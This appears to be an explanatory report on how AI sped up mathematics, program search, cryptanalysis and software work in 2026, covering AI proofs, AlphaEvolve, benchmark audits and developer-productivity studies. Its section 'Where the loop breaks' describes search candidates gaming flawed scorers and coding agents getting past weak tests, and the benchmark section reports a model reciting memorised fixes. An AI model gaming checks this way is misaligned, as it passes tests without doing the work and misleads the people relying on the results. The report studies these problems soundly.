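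The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. This is one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that such a flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

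The speed came partly from scale. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, and the agents on all the Navier–Stokes teams together sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing bill at several million dollars, more than the prize is worth.

People also steered the search. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, some to prove and some to disprove. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then considered Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also shared each group's best ideas with the others. Fewer than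 half of the roughly 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents wrote went into Navier–Stokes. The rest went into other problems, including Millennium problems that the agents did not solve.

The 88 hours also leave out the human work on which the proof depends. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent years developing a way to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had a version for the Euler equations, but its outside force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The AI completed the remaining step, which Quanta Magazine describes as finding a way to build such a series with a smooth force.

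The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but had raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Coverage at the time, such as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude.

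The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and no outsider had seen it before. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* followed the checking as it happened. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the proof shortly before noon on the same day, and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University did so a few hours later. The search for redefined terms took longer because it can't run on several processors at once.

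A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched it. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The certificate gives no time or cost for finding the proof, so the Riemann hypothesis is a better example of fast checking than of fast discovery.

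On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that offers a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced without AI. The coincidence allows an unusually direct comparison with human checking. One expert, Brian Conrad, had already been studying the manuscript for months. It looked good so far, but many number theorists were still withholding judgement because an earlier proof by Masullo had failed.

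### Understanding a proof that nobody has read

When the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof, no person understood it. Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's own four-page paper contained "nonsensical statements". His main objection, which would apply to a better paper too, is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and the proof doesn't explain this even though Lean establishes that its symbols follow the rules.

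Mathematicians have previously verified a proof before fully understanding it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to the talk from Lean, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written that proof and could explain its ideas, whereas people have to extract the ideas in the Riemann proof from the code.

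AI is speeding up that work as well. Rubinstein (2026) used three AI systems to write *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the proof. The first version, which appeared one day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it states in ordinary mathematical terms but does not prove. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks of the shorter version finished the next day.

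Shortening a Lean proof is an ideal job for AI because the checker can confirm at once that the shorter version still works. There is no such check on whether a reader has understood an explanation. Bloom's work on the first problem in the Erdős catalogue shows what explaining a proof can involve. The problem, which dates from 1931, is how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every selection from them must have a different sum. GPT-6 Astra used an argument based on matrices to find that they fit more tightly than Erdős had conjectured. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom still describe such accounts as placeholders until someone writes a proper paper.

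For now, writing up a proof can take longer than finding it. Alpöge had been working on fluid equations with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and by August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster called the project's first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". They released their results sixteen days later, earlier than planned, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a quarter of those sixteen days.

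### Credit and the supply of problems

Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried because OpenAI had heard about their progress. OpenAI confirms that rumours about two solved Millennium problems prompted its effort, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. In his statement, Buckmaster seemed to suggest that OpenAI or its agents might have benefited from work the pair had done with the company's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

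According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the wider issue is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they can't, the fastest provers will be least useful for unpublished work, which is where mathematicians would most like to have them. The dispute also leaves out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, to whom both teams owed the most. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story.

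Tao worries about how such races affect the field. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he observes that a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem before the original project is finished. Mathematicians then have a reason to keep promising directions secret, contrary to centuries of open science. Tao also describes good open problems as a resource that AI is "mining" faster than it renews itself. The supply of problems is then a bottleneck, because solving them ten times as fast requires ten times as many worthwhile ones, and until now people have supplied most of them.

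Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who likewise thinks that AI is starting to automate proof but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up profound new areas. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

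Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, responds that AI has solved a Millennium problem even without being able to ask such questions. He concludes that solving well-posed problems is already very valuable, and he expects it to be even more valuable in AI research. But he largely accepts Ord's description of mathematics. Inventing topology or group theory mattered more than settling any single conjecture, and mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because trying to solve them may lead to new theory.

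Ord and Patel thus disagree more about which part of mathematics matters than about what AI can do. Patel's answer is good enough for someone who needs a particular theorem, perhaps to show that an algorithm works. But Ord's objection matters more when judging the progress of mathematics as a subject, at least until AI systems produce theories that mathematicians adopt.

There is some early evidence that AI can pose mathematical questions. Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, posed one about graphs in 1996 that AlphaProof Nexus has now proved. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, helped people formulate two conjectures, one of which AlphaProof Nexus then proved. Computers can clearly produce many conjectures, but it is harder to automate judging whether they matter.

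This gives mathematicians more to do, as long as they still make the judgements. In his congress lecture, described in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said the question for the field is more what its goals and values are than how good AI will become. He also told Patel in an interview that teams of humans and AI will dominate mathematics for a long time. If that is right, making proofs easier to produce raises the demand for people who can choose problems, check statements and explain results, which is a reason to train more mathematicians. The argument would weaken if AI became good at those tasks too, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both arrived sooner than most people expected.

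### Has mathematics as a whole sped up?

Checking has sped up the most. A few people with large computers verified 17 million lines within a day or so, while a 940-page manuscript can take an expert months to check. This speedup applies only to proofs in Lean, but AI is also making it much faster to put proofs into Lean, as with Fermat's last theorem, which took 11 days.

Finding proofs has clearly become faster too, but the speedup is hard to quantify. It would be wrong to divide the roughly 90 years the Navier–Stokes question was open by 88 hours, because the AI started from what people had learned in those years. A fixed set of problems gives a fairer comparison. On Bloom's 68 conjectures, four recent models solved none and the next one solved two on the same budget. That is progress, but it gives no speedup ratio because the baseline is zero, and 63 of the 68 were still open after all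 the extra attempts.

The number of new theorems has also risen. According to Patel, AI companies produced hundreds of important results in 2026, partly to advertise upcoming models. Such counts over-represent areas where AI works well. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their successes concentrated in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Lean's library is mature and problems break easily into parts. In other areas, a model may have to build the basic theory in Lean before it can state its argument. According to the tally in *From Solvers to Research*, Tao's register of AI work on Erdős problems contains more literature searches, formalisations and collaborations with people than solutions by AI alone.

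If progress means what mathematicians understand, there is little evidence of a speedup. Explanations are arriving faster than they used to, but far more slowly than proofs, and the backlog of unexplained proofs is growing. Amdahl's law limits the speedup here, as it does for a whole pipeline. Suppose finding and checking a proof used to take four fifths of the time from a question to a result that other mathematicians can use, and writing and digesting it took the rest. Even if AI made finding and checking instant, the field would move only five times as fast until AI also shortened the writing and digesting. These proportions are invented, but Buckmaster and Alpöge's sixteen days suggest that writing and digesting already take longer than finding and checking in some projects.

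The economic value of these theorems depends on whether anyone outside mathematics uses them. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, but the proof has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. A much less famous result may be of more direct use. Tsoukalas and colleagues applied AlphaProof Nexus to a method for problems in which one side tries to minimise what the other tries to maximise. They let it choose the method's step sizes as well as prove how fast the method converges. It found a new schedule of steps with a better guarantee: the error shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of steps. Other researchers have already extended the result.

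## Algorithm design: searching for better programs with an automatic score

An algorithm for everyday use mainly has to run faster, use less memory or fit more jobs onto the same machines than the one it replaces. A computer can measure each of these, so a program gets a graded score, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. An AI system can therefore write thousands of versions of a program, score them all and keep building on the best. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. It followed the company's AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and FunSearch, which used a language model to improve single functions of up to 20 lines. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

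### How the loop works

The user supplies a starting program that works, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes a scoring function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. The rest is a loop:

```
database = [starting program with its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick(database)
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores
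    edit = language_model(prompt)
    child = apply(edit, parent)
    child_score = score(child)
    add child and child_score to database

return the best program in database
```

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one turn of the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The database supplies a parent that labels 86.2 percent of test images correctly and an earlier version that managed 79.6 percent. The prompt contains both programs, their scores and a request for a new idea. The language model writes that the parent's network has only three blocks of layers and proposes six, along with a training method that discourages very large weights. It gives the change as pairs of old and new lines. The system replaces the old lines, trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy. If the result beats 86.2 percent, the new program will probably become a parent. If the program crashes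 or scores badly, the search continues without it. The model's reasons for the change don't affect the score.

The database also keeps a variety of programs that are not the best, because a search that always builds on the current best program can get stuck. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier ones, results were clearly worse on both tasks they tested.

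For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve improves a program that searches for an answer instead of one that outputs the answer directly. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

### Faster searches and small gains

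The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, a saving of about 2 percent and the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on AI scientists at a Max Planck institute in Germany, called AlphaEvolve probably the first successful case of general-purpose language models making new discoveries. Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, because additions and moving numbers around in memory also take time.

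Google's data centres provide a more practical test. A machine there can run out of memory while much of its processor is still free, which strands the processor. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google already used to choose a machine for each job, and found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of both scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine on which it would take 80 percent of the free processor capacity and 20 percent of the free memory scores −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The rule picks the first machine, which still has half of each left afterwards. The second would have had 80 percent of its free memory left, but only 20 percent of its free processor capacity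 to use with it.

A simulator scored each candidate by replaying past workloads. The team tested the winner on recent workloads the search had not used, then deployed it in every data centre. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator, which is good evidence that the score measured what Google wanted in this case.

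AlphaEvolve also improved one of the kernels (small programs that run on AI chips) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel splits large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve's rule for splitting them made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

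Engineers used to spend several months on this kind of tuning, and AlphaEvolve takes days. If three months became three days, finding the improvement would be about 30 times as fast, while the improvement itself made the training run 1 percent shorter.

For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, recovering 0.7 percent saves $70 million a year for as long as the rule stays in use, far more than a search is likely to cost. A start-up with a computing bill of $100,000 would save $700, which would not pay for the time it takes to write the scoring function. Search of this kind is therefore most worthwhile for companies that run the same program on an enormous scale. Saving another 0.7 percent the next year would require a new improvement, and there would be a little less waste left to remove.

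### Sixty-seven problems, failures included

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists every problem in its test set where AlphaEvolve failed to improve on the best known answer, which companies rarely do for their AI. The team, which included Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, chose 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others.

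The clearest gain was that four mathematicians could cover many areas without becoming specialists in each, because preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average. On one problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves, a search using the cheapest language model beat the published record for a few dollars. That model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, whose output cost 30 times as much. But on a harder problem, the cheapest model never found the most elaborate constructions.

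Expert advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results, and subject experts always did better with it than other users. In one experiment, it searched for the smallest set of points with a certain property but did not match the best known size. When the researchers ran it again and told it only what size was possible, it quickly found much better sets, and eventually some that matched the known size.

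Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. This is plausible, since the method combines and adjusts what the model already knows. If so, the size of the benefit depends on how many such overlooked results exist, which nobody knows.

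### What program search achieved in 2026

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses inside and outside the company. Some of the results with a clear baseline are:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Deciding what Google's caches keep in fast memory | Two days of search replaced months of human work |
| Google's Spanner database | 20 percent less extra writing to storage |
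| Training a large model at Klarna, a payments company | Twice as fast |
| Machine-learned simulation of molecules at Schrödinger, a software company | About four times as fast |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4 percent more efficient |
| A neural network for planning power flows in a grid | Finds a workable solution in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent |

Several of these gains are much larger than Google's 1 percent, probably partly because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning the programs that train Gemini. The percentages also apply to very different amounts of activity. FM Logistic saves a little over 15,000 kilometres of driving a year. If that is the same 10.4 percent, the routes totalled about 150,000 kilometres, which one or two long-haul lorries can cover in a year. Saving a tenth of that is probably worth far less than saving 0.7 percent of Google's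 computing. The list contains only successes, so it can't show how often a new customer should expect to succeed.

The method has spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. This result and the $6 circle-packing search in *optimize_anything* suggest that, for many problems, a good scoring function is scarcer than access to a particular company's AI.

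The most striking algorithmic results of 2026 came from proofs rather than scored search. When a 48-multiplication method is applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, the work of multiplying two n×n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news page, reports that mathematicians have not yet fully verified the proof and that the algorithms behind it are too impractical to use today. OpenAI also found a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, which companies use to plan production and transport. The algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the limit on its number of steps depends on the number of variables and constraints, not on how large the numbers in the problem are. If the matrix proof holds up, it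 improves the exponent far more than AlphaEvolve did, but it does not yet save any computing time, while a four-term scheduling formula of no theoretical interest saves Google 0.7 percent.

### Where the loop breaks

Program search becomes harder when each score takes a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on each, but scoring 5,000 candidates at that rate would take half a million hours. More computers can score many candidates at once, but edits that build on one another have to be scored in sequence. One of the programs that found faster matrix multiplication came from 15 mutations. If every score took a day, 15 successive edits would take at least 15 days. At three weeks a round, the pace of OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiment, they would take 45 weeks. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to problems with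 automatic scoring, and they reduce the computing it needs by testing candidates on easy cases first and dropping those that fail.

A fast score is little use if it rewards the wrong thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to discover which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report a few hours of preparation. The two accounts can be consistent, because a few hours are enough to start a search, but people often learn what they forgot to ask for only when they see the results. The time people spend revising the specification then limits the speed of an otherwise automatic loop.

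Even a correct score can give the search too little guidance. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer together without touching. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. This score met Wei's condition of a graded reward, and designing it required a person who understood the geometry.

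Some candidates score well by exploiting flaws in the scorer, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function that never falls below zero but the scorer checks only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points still gets full marks. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the search tries thousands of candidates and builds on whatever scores best. Once one candidate exploits a flaw to raise its score, the exploit will spread through the database. The same problem arises when coding agents get past weak software tests.

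The usual remedy is to restrict the search so that fewer errors are possible. For matrix multiplication, the scorer rounds the numbers in each candidate method to the nearest whole or half, which allows an exact check. In the data centres, the new rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already confirmed can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. These restrictions also rule out improvements that would need deeper changes to the program.

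The last limit is how much room for improvement the problem leaves. A score can rank two programs, but it doesn't measure how much better a third could be. AlphaEvolve improved the record for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924, a change of less than one part in 100,000. For multiplying 3×3 matrices, it matched the known record of 23 multiplications but didn't beat it. Nobody has proved that 23 is the minimum, so the known method may already be optimal, or the search may have been too weak to find a better one.

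Theory can sometimes fill that gap. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen proofs of how hard certain problems are to solve, even approximately. If such a proof shows, for instance, that no fast algorithm can get within 1 percent of the best answer, engineers can stop looking for one.

### Discoveries that force people to replace things

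Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, has the same advantages as the rest of algorithm design. An attack either recovers the secret key or fails, and researchers can test an idea on a weakened version of a cipher before trying the full one. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that this exact and immediate feedback makes the field uniquely suited to AI, unlike fields that depend on slow laboratory experiments. However, a better attack weakens existing protection rather than making programs run faster.

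RSA is a widely used method for encrypting data and signing documents. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number, and a key's length is the size of that number in bits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The 1024-bit keys were already outdated, but anyone who still relies on them now has a stronger reason to replace them. This involves finding every device and program that uses one, issuing new keys and testing that everything still works, which costs money and only restores the security the owners thought they had.

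The timing of a discovery strongly affects how much people have to replace. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, developed with its Claude Mythos Preview model, on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate in a US government competition. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that experts had already examined HAWK for two years, that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and that the designers then withdrew HAWK. Few people had to replace anything, because HAWK was not yet a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, considers this an ideal time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is moving to post-quantum methods, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it is better to find the weak ones before everybody adopts them.

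Some of the new standards have already had such a test, in four papers that Anthropic released on November 30. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper gives new quantum-computer attacks, which would need more steps than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three support the standards' security. Cryptanalysis can thus also give people better grounds to trust what they are about to install.

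Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and remove several unapproved encryption methods. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. Those findings are unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious they are. Experts cited by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but still advise businesses to switch to post-quantum methods quickly.

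AI does much less to speed up the replacement. When models from Google and Anthropic found an 18-year-old flaw in the software that starts many computers, programmers had a fix in the code by October 15. AIAIAI.FYI reports that manufacturers are still releasing the fix one computer model at a time and that Anthropic expects the process to take months. Organisations can make future discoveries less disruptive by building systems that let them easily swap one encryption method for another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness, since any single method may turn out to be weak.

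## Software: tests, code review and real use

A programmer can measure whether a new algorithm is faster before anyone uses it. But most software work starts from something vaguer, such as a customer's complaint, and the programmer first has to work out what would count as fixing it.

### From a request to a working program

Django, a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python, once had a bug in how it checked usernames. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes it as an example. Django's code is public, so anyone can report a bug, and the report serves as a rough specification. A programmer or an AI agent finds the faulty code, changes it and adds tests for the new behaviour. A server runs these tests along with all the older ones. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, then reviews the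 change and either merges it into the project's code or rejects it. Users get the change with the next release, and their complaints start the cycle again.

The time between merging a change and its use varies widely. A web company can put a change on its own servers within minutes, but the fix for the flaw that AI found in computers' start-up software will take months to reach everyone.

Here is a simplified version of Django's username check, with four tests:

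```
import re

def valid_username(name):
    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None

assert valid_username("maria")
assert valid_username("j.smith+work")
assert not valid_username("")
assert not valid_username("maria smith")
```

The pattern in the third line of code is meant to accept only names made up of letters, digits and the characters `_ . @ + -`. All four tests pass, but the function wrongly accepts "maria" followed by a line break. The dollar sign is meant to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a line break at the end of a text. On a site that relied on this check alone, someone could open a second account whose name looks exactly like Maria's. Django fixed this by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

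A fifth test would have caught this bug, but only if someone had thought of line breaks. Formal verification removes the need to think of every bad input. The programmer writes a specification that covers all inputs and proves that the program meets it, with a proof checker such as Lean. For this function, the specification could be:

*For every text s, the function accepts s exactly when s has at least one character and every character in s is a letter, a digit or one of _ . @ + -*

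A line break isn't on the list, so nobody could prove that the old function meets this specification, and anyone who tried would probably find out why. The corrected function does meet it. However, "letter" includes the letters of every alphabet, so a name with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a" also meets the specification, even though it looks just like Maria's. The proof rules out every mistake in the code, but it doesn't show that the specification fails to address lookalike names.

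This specification is about as long as the function itself. A full specification of an online shop would have to cover refunds, failed payments, two customers who buy the last item at the same moment, and the behaviour of other companies' payment systems. People would have to agree on all of it and revise it whenever the shop changed. Formal verification is therefore most worthwhile for small programs with a stable purpose, where errors would be serious. Two of the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fit this description, because "never accept a false proof" is a short, stable requirement. AI has made proofs in Lean much easier to write, so it should become worthwhile to verify more software, but a shop's owners would still have to specify what they want from it, because only they know.

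### Why passing the tests is a poor measure

For two years, the usual way to compare AI programmers was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change counts as correct if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9 percent, OpenAI stopped reporting results and advised other companies to do the same.

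OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many tests were so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. One problem's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem report, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests checked for behavior that the report did not describe. One report describes a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests also cover two others.

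About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are flawed. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, only three points above the record. Models can still pass flawed tests by remembering the answers, because the original fixes are public and have ended up in training data. When OpenAI's testers gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of the Django username problem, it wrote out the fix, including the line numbers. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, although it had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors.

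Better tests would correct these flaws, but a good change also has to leave the code easy to maintain. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. They work at Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers list the faults, called blockers, that would make them reject a change outright. A change with a blocker scores zero, and other changes earn points for lesser qualities such as readability.

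One task shows a kind of flaw that tests miss. A C++ program prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to route them all through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. No test of the program's current output can detect this, and the maintainer treats it as a blocker.

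FrontierCode also checks the tests that agents write by running them on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that "maria" is a valid username would pass both before and after Django's fix, so it would not show whether the fix worked. Other checks limit which files an agent may change, and a language model grades readability and style. According to Lu and colleagues' own analysis, FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81 percent less often than SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommends as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

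In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the first version of FrontierCode, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first among the models it compares, with 49.1 percent. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so these scores can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

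The share of changes that maintainers would merge may be higher than the 49.1 percent score. In the first version, a change without blockers still loses points for style, so the share that passes is at least as high as the score. If version 2.0 uses the same method, maintainers would accept at least about half of the model's changes, on tasks that Cognition chose for their difficulty. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels an intermediate version "Not enough info".

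### Do developers work faster?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run the best-known experiments on this question (METR, 2026). In the first experiment, in early 2025, developers of large open-source projects chose tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. It covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table also includes a METR (2026) survey that asked people to estimate how AI affected their own work.

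| Evidence | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Tasks take 19 percent longer (range: 2 to 39 percent longer) |
| Experiment, late 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Tasks take 18 percent less time (38 percent less to 9 percent more) |
| Experiment, late 2025 | 47 new developers | Tasks take 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more) |
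| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median estimate: 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |

The slowdown in the first row is out of date because the tools are nearly two years old, and it was measured among developers who knew their projects extremely well. The later results suggest a speedup, but both ranges include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they held back some tasks for this reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

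A few missing tasks of this kind can hide a large gain. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI makes three of them ten times faster and doesn't help with the other seven, all ten take 73 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.37. But if the developer submits only the seven that AI doesn't help with, the experiment will show no speedup. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from giving up their AI tools.

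TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains in the same data. Developers finished tasks 6 percent faster overall with AI, and 12 percent faster where they had expected it to help a lot. The estimate for the developer who gained the most was 25 percent. These figures are far below the tripling reported in the survey, though they leave out tasks that developers never submitted.

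The survey, by contrast, probably overstates AI's benefits. In the first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR employees, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven people reported a tenfold or greater increase in the value of their work on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first experiment were working more slowly with AI, although the two groups did different kinds of work.

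Estimates of how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds can differ even when both are correct. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. AI saves time only on work that the person would have done anyway. This is why METR asked about value separately, and why a threefold speedup on today's tasks doesn't mean three times as much useful software.

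According to METR, nearly all the relevant experiments other than its own took place in 2024 or earlier. The most reliable evidence is therefore about the weakest tools, while evidence on recent agents comes mostly from people's impressions. AI probably speeds up individual developers in 2026, and for some tasks the speedup must be large, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure.

### From faster developers to faster organisations

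Writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of software development, according to Dubach (2026). By Amdahl's law, making coding instant would speed up development by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 if nothing else got faster. AI agents now also write tests and search for bugs, so they can help with more than this share, but customers still have to explain what they want and someone has to decide whether to release the software.

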